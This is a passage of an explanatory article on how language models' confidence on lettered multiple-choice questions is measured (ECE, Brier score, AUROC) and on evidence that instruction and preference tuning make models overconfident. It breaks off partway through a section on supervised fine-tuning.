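# Calibration on multiple-choice questions: how preference tuning makes language models overconfident, and whether entropy regularisation corrects it

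## What does it mean for a model to be calibrated on multiple-choice questions?

A predictor is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text, so when it answers a multiple-choice question, each answer letter gets a probability. Across all the questions where the top letter gets about 70%, the model is calibrated at that level if about 70% of those answers are correct, and overconfident if only half are.

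Large models tend to be well calibrated after their first stage of training. Most people use versions trained further on instructions and human preferences, which tend to be less well calibrated, nearly always because they are overconfident. In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as universal across the models and preference-training methods they examined. Overconfidence matters wherever a confidence figure determines what happens next, such as whether a doctor reviews a program's diagnosis.

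### From a question to four probabilities

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position it computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To put a four-option question to the model, a researcher writes out the question, lists the options under letters and stops just before the answer. This prompt adapts an item from *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of how small formatting choices change multiple-choice scores:

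```
Question: In which form does silicon most often occur in nature?
A. Metallic element
B. Sulfide
C. Fluoride
D. Oxide
Answer:
```

The next token should be a letter. The researcher reads the logits of A, B, C and D at that position, without needing the model to write an answer, and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the four logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the sum of all four results.

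Suppose the logits are 3 for A, 2 for B, 1 for C and 4 for D. The exponentials are 20.1, 7.4, 2.7 and 54.6, which sum to 84.8. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives option probabilities of 0.237, 0.087, 0.032 and 0.644. The model's answer is D, which is correct, and its confidence is 0.644.

Xiao and colleagues take the probability of each letter among all tokens in the vocabulary and divide it by the total for the four letters. This gives the same quantity, because the sum over the whole vocabulary cancels. The division discards how much probability the four letters had in total. A model that put only a fifth of its probability on the letters, and the rest on openings such as "The" or "Sure", could therefore end up with the same option probabilities as a model that put everything on the letters.

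The model's probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, and an option whose logit is one higher than another's is always e times as probable, or about 2.7 times. Widening the gaps between logits therefore makes the model more confident without changing its answer, and narrowing them makes it less confident.

Temperature is the simplest way to do either. It is a single number T that divides all the logits before softmax. The spread of the resulting probabilities has its own measure, entropy: multiply each probability by its natural logarithm, add up the products and flip the sign. Entropy is zero when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, about 1.39 for four options, when each has 25%. For the silicon question:

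| Temperature | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.002 | 0.865 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.032 | 0.644 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.276 | 0.167 | 0.102 | 0.455 | 1.25 |

D has the highest probability in every row. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that T never changes which option has the highest probability, so it cannot change accuracy. A very large T pushes every option towards 25%, and a T close to zero pushes the top option towards 100%.

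### Why multiple choice is the usual test bed

A model's confidence is hard to measure on open questions because the same answer can be worded in many ways. Asked to name the first president of the United States, a model might write "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and its probability is split across all such wordings. The probability of any one wording is therefore a poor measure of how sure the model is of the fact. For this reason, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) argue in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that a model must see the options before it chooses. They also found poorer calibration when the model had to write out the chosen option in full than when it had to give only a letter. Letter answers are few, fixed in advance and one token long, and checking them takes no judgement.

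An older method showed the model the question without the options, scored the full text of each candidate answer separately and chose the most probable. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) lists the method's drawbacks. The probability of a sentence depends on how common its words and grammar are, so a genuine line from *Macbeth* can score lower than a plainer sentence when the question is which one Shakespeare wrote. Longer answers need a correction for length. The model also has to run once per option, or twice with some corrections, while the lettered format needs only one run. The lettered format was more accurate on 16 of 20 datasets, with an average gain of 9.7 points.

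A weakness of the lettered format is that the model must connect each letter to the text beside it. Robinson and colleagues show that GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, did this badly. In one example, it gave A the highest probability when A stood for pizza, and still did after they reordered the options so that A stood for French beans. The probability such a model gives an option therefore depends partly on the option's letter. Newer models are steadier, at least in aggregate. *Mind the Gap* reports that the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, stayed within a range of about one percentage point across five random shuffles of the options.

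Companies that sell models through an API usually don't expose every token's logit, so most experiments in this field use models whose weights anyone can download. The most common source of questions is MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions on 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law.

### Measuring the mismatch

Guo and colleagues give the definition that most later work follows. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1, the answers it gives with confidence p are correct with probability p. For example, about 80 of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8 should be correct.

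No finite test can check calibration exactly, because hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence. Researchers instead group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare the mean confidence in each bin with the share of answers that are correct. A reliability diagram plots these pairs, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points lie below it. The diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so a large gap may come from only a few questions.

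Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each group weighted by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |share correct − mean confidence|

In an invented example, a model answers ten multiple-choice questions. It gets seven right, with confidences of 0.98, 0.96, 0.92, 0.75, 0.73, 0.71 and 0.53, and three wrong, with confidences of 0.94, 0.55 and 0.43. If we sort the answers by confidence into ten groups of width 0.1, only four groups contain any answers.

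| Confidence | Answers | Mean confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.080 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 3 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.081 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.043 |

The contributions add up to an ECE of 0.212, which papers may also report as 21.2%. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so the second row, where the model is underconfident, adds to the total like the others. Mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.70, so the model is overconfident by only 0.05 on average, about a quarter of its ECE.

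### Calibration without skill

Two extreme models show that a lower ECE does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. The first assigns 100% confidence to every answer it gives. All its answers therefore fall in one group with mean confidence 1, and its ECE is 1 minus its accuracy, which is its error rate. The second assigns 25% to each of four options and picks one at random. Its ECE is zero because it is right a quarter of the time, which matches its confidence. Xiao and colleagues use this second case to argue that calibration alone is not enough to make a model good.

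Milder versions of both extremes occur in practice. A model that is always certain and gets 95% of an easy test right has an ECE of only 0.05. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can mislead in this way when accuracy is high. At the other extreme, *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several confidence signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. Confidence that the models stated in words had an ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.070 for a signal based on consensus in the models' behaviour. The stated confidence had the lower ECE largely because it stayed close to the average success rate, and it was worse than the consensus signal at telling right answers from wrong ones.

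So most studies report a second measure alongside ECE, such as the Brier score or AUROC. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. For the ten answers above, the mistake at 0.94 confidence adds 0.88 to the sum of squares, the correct answer at 0.98 adds 0.0004, and the average over all ten is 0.182. AUROC ignores calibration. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means confidence separates them no better than chance. The seven right and three wrong answers form 21 pairs, and the right answer has higher confidence in 15 of them, which gives an AUROC of 0.71.

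A forecaster that assigns a confidence of 0.70 to each of the same ten answers has an ECE of zero, because seven of the ten are right. Its AUROC is 0.5 and its Brier score is 0.21. It is far better than the model on ECE but worse on the other two measures. The Brier score can differ from ECE in its ranking because it rewards both calibration and the separation of answers that deserve high confidence from answers that deserve low confidence. In the comparison of signals just described, the consensus signal had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171) despite its higher ECE.

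The Brier score can also mislead. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of calibration across languages, found that a Llama 3 model had its worst ECE in Chinese, about 0.42, but also one of its best Brier scores outside English. The model was failing at the task, and a low probability on an answer that is nearly always wrong gives a low squared error. The study advises against interpreting calibration scores where accuracy is no better than chance.

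### Why published ECEs are hard to compare

ECE depends partly on how answers are grouped, which papers often mention only in passing. Guo and colleagues divide the confidence scale from 0 to 1 into 15 equal intervals. Kadavath and colleagues instead sort answers by confidence and form ten groups with equal numbers of answers. With only two equal-count groups, the ten invented answers have an ECE of 0.06 instead of 0.212. The top five have a mean confidence of 0.91 and 80% accuracy, and the bottom five have 0.59 and 60%. ECE falls because overconfident and underconfident answers now share a group, so their gaps partly cancel. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) describes this cancellation as one of several defects of ECE. In its experiments on image classifiers, the choice of metric could change which method of correcting confidence performed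 best.

The number of groups matters less with realistic samples than with ten answers. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) scored the same predictions under five grouping rules and got ECEs between 0.133 and 0.156, with the untreated confidences worst under every rule. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) tested the numerical confidence that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stated on MMLU questions, and found that the ECE changed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 groups. ECE is harder to measure reliably in this case because many of the stated numbers are the same few values, such as 95 and 100, so a small shift in a group boundary moves many answers at once.

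ECE also depends on which probabilities are counted. Standard ECE uses only the top answer's probability, so the other three could be badly off without affecting it. Nixon and colleagues propose variants that cover every option, and Xiao and colleagues report both kinds, as confidence ECE and classwise ECE. The two are not interchangeable, because counting every option adds many small probabilities on wrong answers, which tend to be nearly correct in absolute terms and pull the average error down. Kadavath and colleagues note that the top-answer version gives the larger figure. They use it for their ECEs but draw their calibration charts from all options, so the charts include probabilities that the ECEs leave out.

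Measured ECE also depends on the number of questions. Even a perfectly calibrated model will be a little off in each group by chance, and because ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these errors add up instead of cancelling out. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times with 200 examples and 15 equal-width groups, and the measured ECE was systematically well above zero. Using groups with equal numbers of examples reduced this bias, and the best number of groups grew with the sample size. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated models, so a small test raises a well-calibrated model's ECE more than an overconfident model's, which makes the difference between them look smaller than it is.

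Estimates of expected calibration error (ECE) have a large sampling error even with a thousand questions. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, measured an ECE of 0.097 for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 MMLU questions, with a 95% interval from 0.075 to 0.126. At that sample size, a difference of one or two percentage points between models is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

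Measured calibration also depends on details of the prompt as small as a single space. In most vocabularies, "D" and "D with a space before it" are different tokens, and a researcher can read the logits of either. *Mind the Gap* tried both on all 14,042 MMLU test questions, calculating ECE from the top answer only, with ten equal-width groups. For Llama 3.1 8B without further training, adding the space reduced ECE from 2.58% to 0.50% and raised accuracy from 61.5% to 63.9%. Many papers do not report which token they used, and a fivefold difference in ECE is a good reason to distrust comparisons between studies.

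*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.066 on MMLU for the same Llama model, more than ten times the lower figure in *Mind the Gap*. The two papers share a first author, but neither explains the difference. The 2026 paper describes computing ECE over all four options, but that should lower the figure. Some of its Brier scores are also too high for that method. One model with 58% accuracy has a Brier score of 0.416, but an average over four options could not exceed about 0.32 at that accuracy, so the calculation probably used only the top answer.

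Sample size is the likelier cause. The paper does not state how many questions it used, but 15 of the 18 accuracies in its main MMLU results match a whole number of correct answers out of 285, which would be five questions from each of the 57 subjects. If so, each group holds a few dozen answers, and the measured accuracy of a group of 36 with a true accuracy of 70% will be off by about six points on average. I roughly calculate that a perfectly calibrated model would then show an ECE of around 0.05 from chance alone. The ECEs reported for overconfident models, several of them above 0.2, are far too large to be due to chance.

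The most reliable evidence therefore comes from single studies that compare a model before and after a change, using the same questions, prompt and formula.

### The stages of training

The changes of interest here are stages of training, and most chat models go through them in roughly the same order.

Base training comes first and uses by far the most text. The model assigns probabilities to the next token in a passage, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually followed. The penalty is therefore large when that probability is low. Guo and colleagues cite the standard result that the average penalty is lowest only when the model's probabilities match the true ones. This gives some reason to expect a base model to be calibrated, although a real network trained on limited data may not reach the minimum.

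Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training with the same penalty, but on instructions or questions paired with good responses, written by people or by other models. The model learns to imitate these responses, and so to answer requests rather than just continue text. The examples often use a chat template, a fixed layout with special markers for the user's and the assistant's turns. Papers use "instruction-tuned" for models after this stage, and often for models that have also gone through preference tuning.

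Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, replaces imitation with scoring. Raters see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such picks to give each response a score that predicts what raters would prefer. The language model then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable. Left unchecked, this could drive the model towards strange text that happens to score well, so the objective includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Training looks for the model π that maximises

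E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response that the model writes, r the reward, π the model being trained and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) over the model's own responses. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities move further apart. The number β sets the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, so a larger β keeps the model closer to where it started.

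Direct preference optimisation (DPO) aims at the same objective but trains directly on the pairs that raters judged, without a reward model or any scoring of fresh responses. For each pair, training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities that the reference model gives them. β again controls how far the model may move from the reference model. DPO is simpler and cheaper to run than RLHF, which has made it popular with research groups that release their models at every stage. Both methods train on which response raters preferred, and no term in the objective compares the model's confidence with how often it is right.

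## How well calibrated are models before preference tuning?

Large base models are usually well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt labels the options with letters and the model answers with just a letter. The main evidence comes from Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested four of the company's base models, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens.

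The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), QuALITY (long reading passages), LogiQA (logical reasoning) and every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests written by many research groups. On all five, the confidence of the 52-billion-parameter model was close to its accuracy, and in almost all cases calibration improved with model size. Accuracy and calibration had no noticeable correlation across the BIG-Bench tasks, so the larger models were probably not better calibrated just because they got more questions right.

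Open-weight models give similar results. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report MMLU ECEs between 0.04 and 0.10 for six recent base models. Most are near 0.05, which chance alone would probably produce in their sample. *Mind the Gap* reports an even lower ECE for Llama 3.1 8B on the full MMLU test.

Large models can still be poorly calibrated, however. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over three times as many as Anthropic's largest model in these tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), which introduced MMLU, found that GPT-3's average confidence could differ from its accuracy by as much as 24 percentage points. A likely reason is GPT-3's difficulty in connecting letters to options, described above.

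### How the format changes calibration

Kadavath and colleagues varied the question format to see when calibration failed. In one test they replaced the last option of each question with "none of the above", which was then correct whenever the original last option had been. Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration became much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and putting 20 worked examples in the prompt did not help.

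They expect that a model must see the options to be well calibrated, but they did not test the lettered questions with the options hidden. In the closest test, mentioned earlier, the model had to write out its choice. That test used BIG-Bench's default layout, which shows the options without letters, and calibration was worse even though the model could see every option.

A True/False version worked better. It used the correct answer and one random wrong answer to each BIG-Bench question. The model was shown the question with one of these answers below it, and had to pick A if the answer was true or B if it was false.

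When the largest model judged a single answer without comparing it to others, it was well calibrated except at probabilities near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident. This suggests that its trouble with "none of the above" came at least partly from the phrase itself, and not only from failing to recognise that the other options were wrong.

The True/False format was less reliable when the model had written the proposed answer itself. Even with six worked examples in the prompt, the largest model gave almost all its own arithmetic answers more than a 50% chance of being true, although it still tended to give right answers higher probabilities than wrong ones. Calibration in this format varies widely among newer base models. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured ECEs from 0.02 to 0.19 on MMLU answers.

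### Do worked examples help?

Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration on BIG-Bench improved when the prompt contained five solved questions. These came from the same task as the test question, so they showed the model both the layout and the kind of question.

Other experiments found a less consistent benefit. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models on short classification tasks. AGNews asks for the topic of a news story, SST-2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive, and RTE and CB ask whether one statement follows from another. The ECEs of the 30-billion-parameter model were:

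| Task | No examples | 1 example | 4 examples | 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews | 0.261 | 0.043 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| SST-2 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.112 | 0.080 |
| RTE | 0.023 | 0.051 | 0.048 | 0.058 |
| CB | 0.069 | 0.312 | 0.192 | 0.181 |

One example greatly improved calibration on AGNews, where it also raised accuracy from 37% to 83%, but worsened calibration on the other three tasks. With eight examples, calibration on SST-2 was about the same as with none, and on CB it was still much worse. *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022) likewise found that GPT-3 was better calibrated with 2 examples than with 64, although its accuracy was 5.8 points lower. Worked examples therefore don't reliably improve calibration, even if they usually improve accuracy.

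### Why next-token training favours calibration

The penalty in base training, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token, is known as log loss. Suppose that a certain token follows a certain context 70% of the time, and the model gives it probability q. If we group all other tokens together, the expected loss is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

The expected loss, −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), is 0.693 at q = 0.5, 0.611 at q = 0.7, 0.765 at q = 0.9 and 1.389 at q = 0.99. Its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero only at q = 0.7, so the loss is lowest when the model's probability q equals the true frequency. A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The squared difference used in the Brier score is also a proper scoring rule.

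Many reasonable-looking penalties are not proper. If an event happens 70% of the time and the penalty is the distance between the stated probability q and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the expected penalty is 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q, or 0.7 − 0.4q. This falls as q rises, so the best strategy is to claim 100% confidence that the event will happen.

A proper scoring rule alone does not explain why real models are calibrated, because no real model reaches the lowest possible loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can be far from the true probabilities and still be calibrated, provided that no adjustment based on its confidence alone would reduce its loss.

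Suppose a model gets only 60% of the questions right on which it has 70% confidence. Its expected log loss on whether the top answer is correct is −0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3, or 0.696. Replacing 70% with 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, without any new information about individual questions. If the model had been right 70% of the time, replacing 70% with any other number would have increased the loss. The same holds at every level of confidence, so a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such replacement reduces its loss.

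Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a related argument for whole responses. Let A be the set of responses to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. The model gives them a total probability of m, while their actual share of the training text is t. Now multiply the probability of every response in A by a number s and rescale all probabilities to sum to one. The loss changes by

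−t ln s + ln(1 + (s − 1)m)

At s = 1 the slope of this expression is m − t. If the model gives A too much probability, the slope is positive and a slightly smaller s reduces the loss. If it gives A too little, a slightly larger s reduces the loss. Neither change helps if m equals t. That equality guarantees less than a low ECE would, because it compares totals at a single threshold.

Both arguments assume that training finds such easy improvements, but it cannot always do so. Błasiok and colleagues give an example using logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve. One class is spread evenly from −3 to 1 and the other from −1 to 3, so the true probability of the second class is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above that. No S-shaped curve can match these steps, so even the curve with the lowest loss is miscalibrated. A large neural network is flexible enough to correct this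 error, so Błasiok and colleagues expect well-trained networks to be calibrated.

The improvement must also carry over to new data. Developers trained older image classifiers on small datasets, repeating the same images until the classifiers fitted them almost perfectly. Confidence near 100% then gave a low loss on the training images but a high loss on new ones. But developers train language models on so much text that loss on the training text is a good guide to loss on new text.

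### Why this does not guarantee calibration on exam questions

Training minimises the average loss over all the text, and exam questions are a tiny part of it. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with 80% confidence, 990 on ordinary text and 10 on exam questions. If 794 of the ordinary predictions and 6 of the exam answers are correct, the model is right 800 times out of 1,000, so it is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is overconfident by 20 points on the exam questions. Correcting this would reduce the average loss by only about 0.001, and exam questions probably make up much less than 1% of real training text.

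Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a partial answer in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model that can easily tell two kinds of text apart can learn a separate correction for each, and so be calibrated on both. Lettered exam questions are easy to recognise, so a model can learn a correction for them. The researchers acknowledge that their theory strictly covers only the kind of text a model was trained on, and they assume that models behave as if their varied training text had included the test questions.

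That assumption is less likely to hold for unusual questions. "None of the above" was correct in roughly a quarter of the altered MMLU questions. If that option is correct less often in published exams, a model that had matched its training text perfectly would still choose it too rarely.

When people often repeat a mistake in writing, a good predictor of text gives that mistake a high probability. Poor calibration on TruthfulQA, which is made up of such cases, would therefore be consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' account. Yet Kadavath and colleagues found good calibration on it when the model could see lettered options. This may be because the layout resembles an exam with an answer key, where the printed answer is usually right even if the popular belief is wrong.

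### Calibration over meanings

The multiple-choice results could be due to the format, so Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether base models are also calibrated when they answer in their own words. For each question, they sampled 50 answers and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of samples in the largest group. If 35 of the 50 answers meant Paris, its confidence was 70%.

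They ran over 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence. Unlike in the multiple-choice experiments, even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration had no clear relation to accuracy. The authors do not explain this difference. Small models may be worse at matching letters to options than at producing an answer directly.

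Their explanation extends the argument about easy improvements. Suppose a model is 70% confident in Paris and should be 60%. To correct this, it must lower the probability of every sentence that gives Paris as the answer, starting with the first word. It can learn to do so only if it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer. On a lettered question, the model makes this prediction automatically, because the answer is the first token.

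Step-by-step reasoning breaks the condition because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it. As the theory predicts, base models became poorly calibrated on the mathematics problems when they reasoned first. They were underconfident because, on the easier problems, their most common answer was nearly always right but often made up far less than 100% of the samples.

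The researchers also tested the condition directly. They gave five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model a little extra training to predict the distribution of their own final answers from the question alone. The models that learned this easily were the well-calibrated ones. The poorly calibrated cases mostly involved step-by-step reasoning, but the smallest model was also poorly calibrated when answering in full sentences. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although it comes from one model family and one dataset, and parts of the theory are still unproven.

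Calibration also deteriorates as base models write longer texts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared the entropy of a model's predictions as it wrote with its log loss on human text. The two should be equal if the model is as uncertain as its errors warrant. In passages of up to 1,024 tokens, entropy rose steadily above log loss, because each odd word the model produced became part of the context for the next. On encyclopedia articles and stories, models with around 70 billion parameters were nearly as badly affected as small ones. Multiple-choice questions answered with a letter avoid this problem because the model predicts a single token, directly after human-written text.

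## How much calibration is lost, and at which stage of training?

Post-training (everything after base training, including SFT and preference tuning) makes models more overconfident in nearly every direct comparison on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. In the most comprehensive recent test, it raised the average expected calibration error (ECE) of six models from 0.06 to 0.22.

The stage responsible is much less certain, because developers often release only the base model and the final one. SFT alone can reduce calibration, at least when it makes several passes over a small dataset. Few experiments isolate the further effect of preference tuning, and their results conflict.

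### The first comparisons

The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which plots calibration on the same subset of MMLU questions for the base model and the post-trained model. OpenAI describes the base model as highly calibrated and acknowledges that post-training hurt calibration significantly. The ECEs usually quoted from the plots are 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after post-training.

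OpenAI grouped the probabilities of all four options, which makes overconfidence look smaller than counting only the top answer would. Suppose a model's average confidence is 90% but it gets only 70% of questions right, so the top option's probability is 20 points too high on average. The other three options share 10% of the probability but contain the right answer 30% of the time, so together they are 20 points too low. The total error is 40 points, or 10 per option, which is half the top-answer gap. By this reckoning, GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 would correspond to a top-answer ECE of roughly 0.15.

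The plots cannot show which training stage reduced calibration. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF and with extra SFT examples to correct particular behaviours, and the second plot shows their combined effect.

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with Llama 2 70B, a Meta model that anyone could download, and found that the chat version was generally worse calibrated than the base version. The models wrote short answers to 1,000 trivia questions, 1,000 science exam questions and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, so the result does not depend on answer letters.

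The chat version was also generally worse on a second measure, which tracks a model's accuracy when it answers only the questions it is most confident about. This may mean that post-training did more than inflate every confidence figure by a similar amount. However, the measure also falls when a model gets more questions wrong, so it is weaker evidence of poor separation between right and wrong answers than a lower AUROC would be.

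Tian and colleagues attribute the loss to RLHF. But Meta applied SFT to the chat version before RLHF, so this comparison cannot separate the effects of the two stages either.

### Six models, each measured three ways

The fullest recent test is by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who asked whether the training or the chat template causes the loss of calibration. They measured the calibration of six open-weight models on MMLU in three conditions: the base model, the tuned model with the same plain prompt, and the tuned model with its chat template. The table also gives the tuned model's error rate with the template.

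| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, chat template | Error rate, tuned, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |
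| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 | 0.271 |

ECE rose at both steps for all six models. Tuning also raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, and the template added another 1.1, but confidence rose much more than accuracy.

A model that is always certain has an ECE equal to its error rate. Gemma 3 4B's ECE has reached its error rate, and can slightly exceed it if the model is underconfident on a few questions. Gemma 3 27B's ECE is almost equal to its error rate. ECE is 80% to 90% of the error rate for the two Qwen models and a little over half for the two Llama models.

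Relative to their error rates, the larger models are hardly less overconfident than the smaller ones. Llama 3.1 70B has a much lower ECE than the 8B version (0.109 against 0.167), but it also makes about a third fewer mistakes, so the ratio of ECE to error rate is about the same for both. The differences between families are much larger than those between sizes, so the developer's training recipe probably matters more than the number of parameters.

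On average, tuning accounts for 0.131 of the increase in ECE and the template for 0.027. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues conclude that post-training is the main cause and that the template makes the miscalibration worse. However, the split differs between model families. For Llama 3.1 8B, tuning and the template each added about 0.05, and for the 70B version the template added slightly more than tuning. The prompt's wording changed along with the template, from a heading that introduced a question with its answer to a request to answer the question, so the increase attributed to the template reflects both changes.

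The sample was probably only 285 questions, as explained earlier, so chance alone could produce most of the base models' ECEs and some of the smaller differences in the table, such as the template's effect on Llama 3.1 70B. But chance could not produce an increase from 0.04 to 0.24.

The paper's ECEs also seem to cover only the probability of the top answer. Its Brier scores suggest this, as explained earlier, and so does Gemma 3 4B's ECE of 0.42. By the halving argument above, an overconfident model with 58% accuracy could reach only about 0.21 if all options counted. If the ECEs do cover only the top answer, OpenAI's 0.074 for GPT-4 should be doubled before comparing it with this table.

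The models were also worse calibrated after tuning when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked them to state their confidence, a result covered in a later section.

### Does the result depend on how confidence is measured?

To some extent it does. Oh and Hwang (2024), in *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, compared the base and tuned versions of seven open models, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks: MMLU, school science questions, medical exam questions, and two tests of everyday common sense, HellaSwag and PIQA. They gave no worked examples and obtained the model's confidence in three ways:

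- **Whole text:** add up the scores of all the tokens in each option's text.
- **Weakest token:** take only the lowest-scoring token in each option's text. This is meant to bring out the difference between options that are nearly identical, such as four masses that differ only in the power of ten.
- **Letter:** read the logits of the option letters, as in the experiments above.

With the whole-text method, top-answer ECE sometimes fell after tuning, as it did for OLMo 7B and Qwen 72B on HellaSwag and for Llama 3 8B on the humanities part of MMLU. When Oh and Hwang measured the error across every option instead, it rose or barely changed in all three cases. With the weakest-token method, even the all-options error fell in four cases. The largest reductions, of about 6%, were for Mistral 7B on the two common-sense tests.

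In the test that Oh and Hwang consider their strictest, which used letters and the all-options measure, calibration got worse for every model on every benchmark. They chose the all-options measure after seeing it rise consistently under the whole-text method, so their choice was not independent of the results. But that choice is unlikely to explain a rise in every case, and a later test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the same pattern with top answers.

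The exceptions also come from methods with known weaknesses. The probability of an option's full text depends on its length and how common its words are. Tuning changes a model's writing style, so it can change those probabilities for reasons unrelated to the model's confidence in the answer.

The models also ranked in much the same order on every benchmark. OLMo 7B always had the largest relative increase in error and Qwen2 72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang infer that the cause lies in the data and methods of post-training, since the models have similar architectures. The ranking agrees with the differences between families in the table above, but it is weaker evidence because a relative increase depends on how small the error was to begin with, and because the models differ greatly in size.

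### What supervised fine-tuning does

To measure the effect of one training stage, researchers need to compare a model immediately before and after it. Zhu, Xu and colleagues did this in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) by running the stages themselves, starting from Meta's base model LLaMA 7B.

For SFT, the researchers used two datasets, cut to the same size. Alpaca contains instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written examples, and OpenAssistant contains conversations written by volunteers. They trained for three passes over each dataset and measured ECE after each pass. Besides MMLU, their tests included predicting ordinary text and recalling names in Wikipedia passages.

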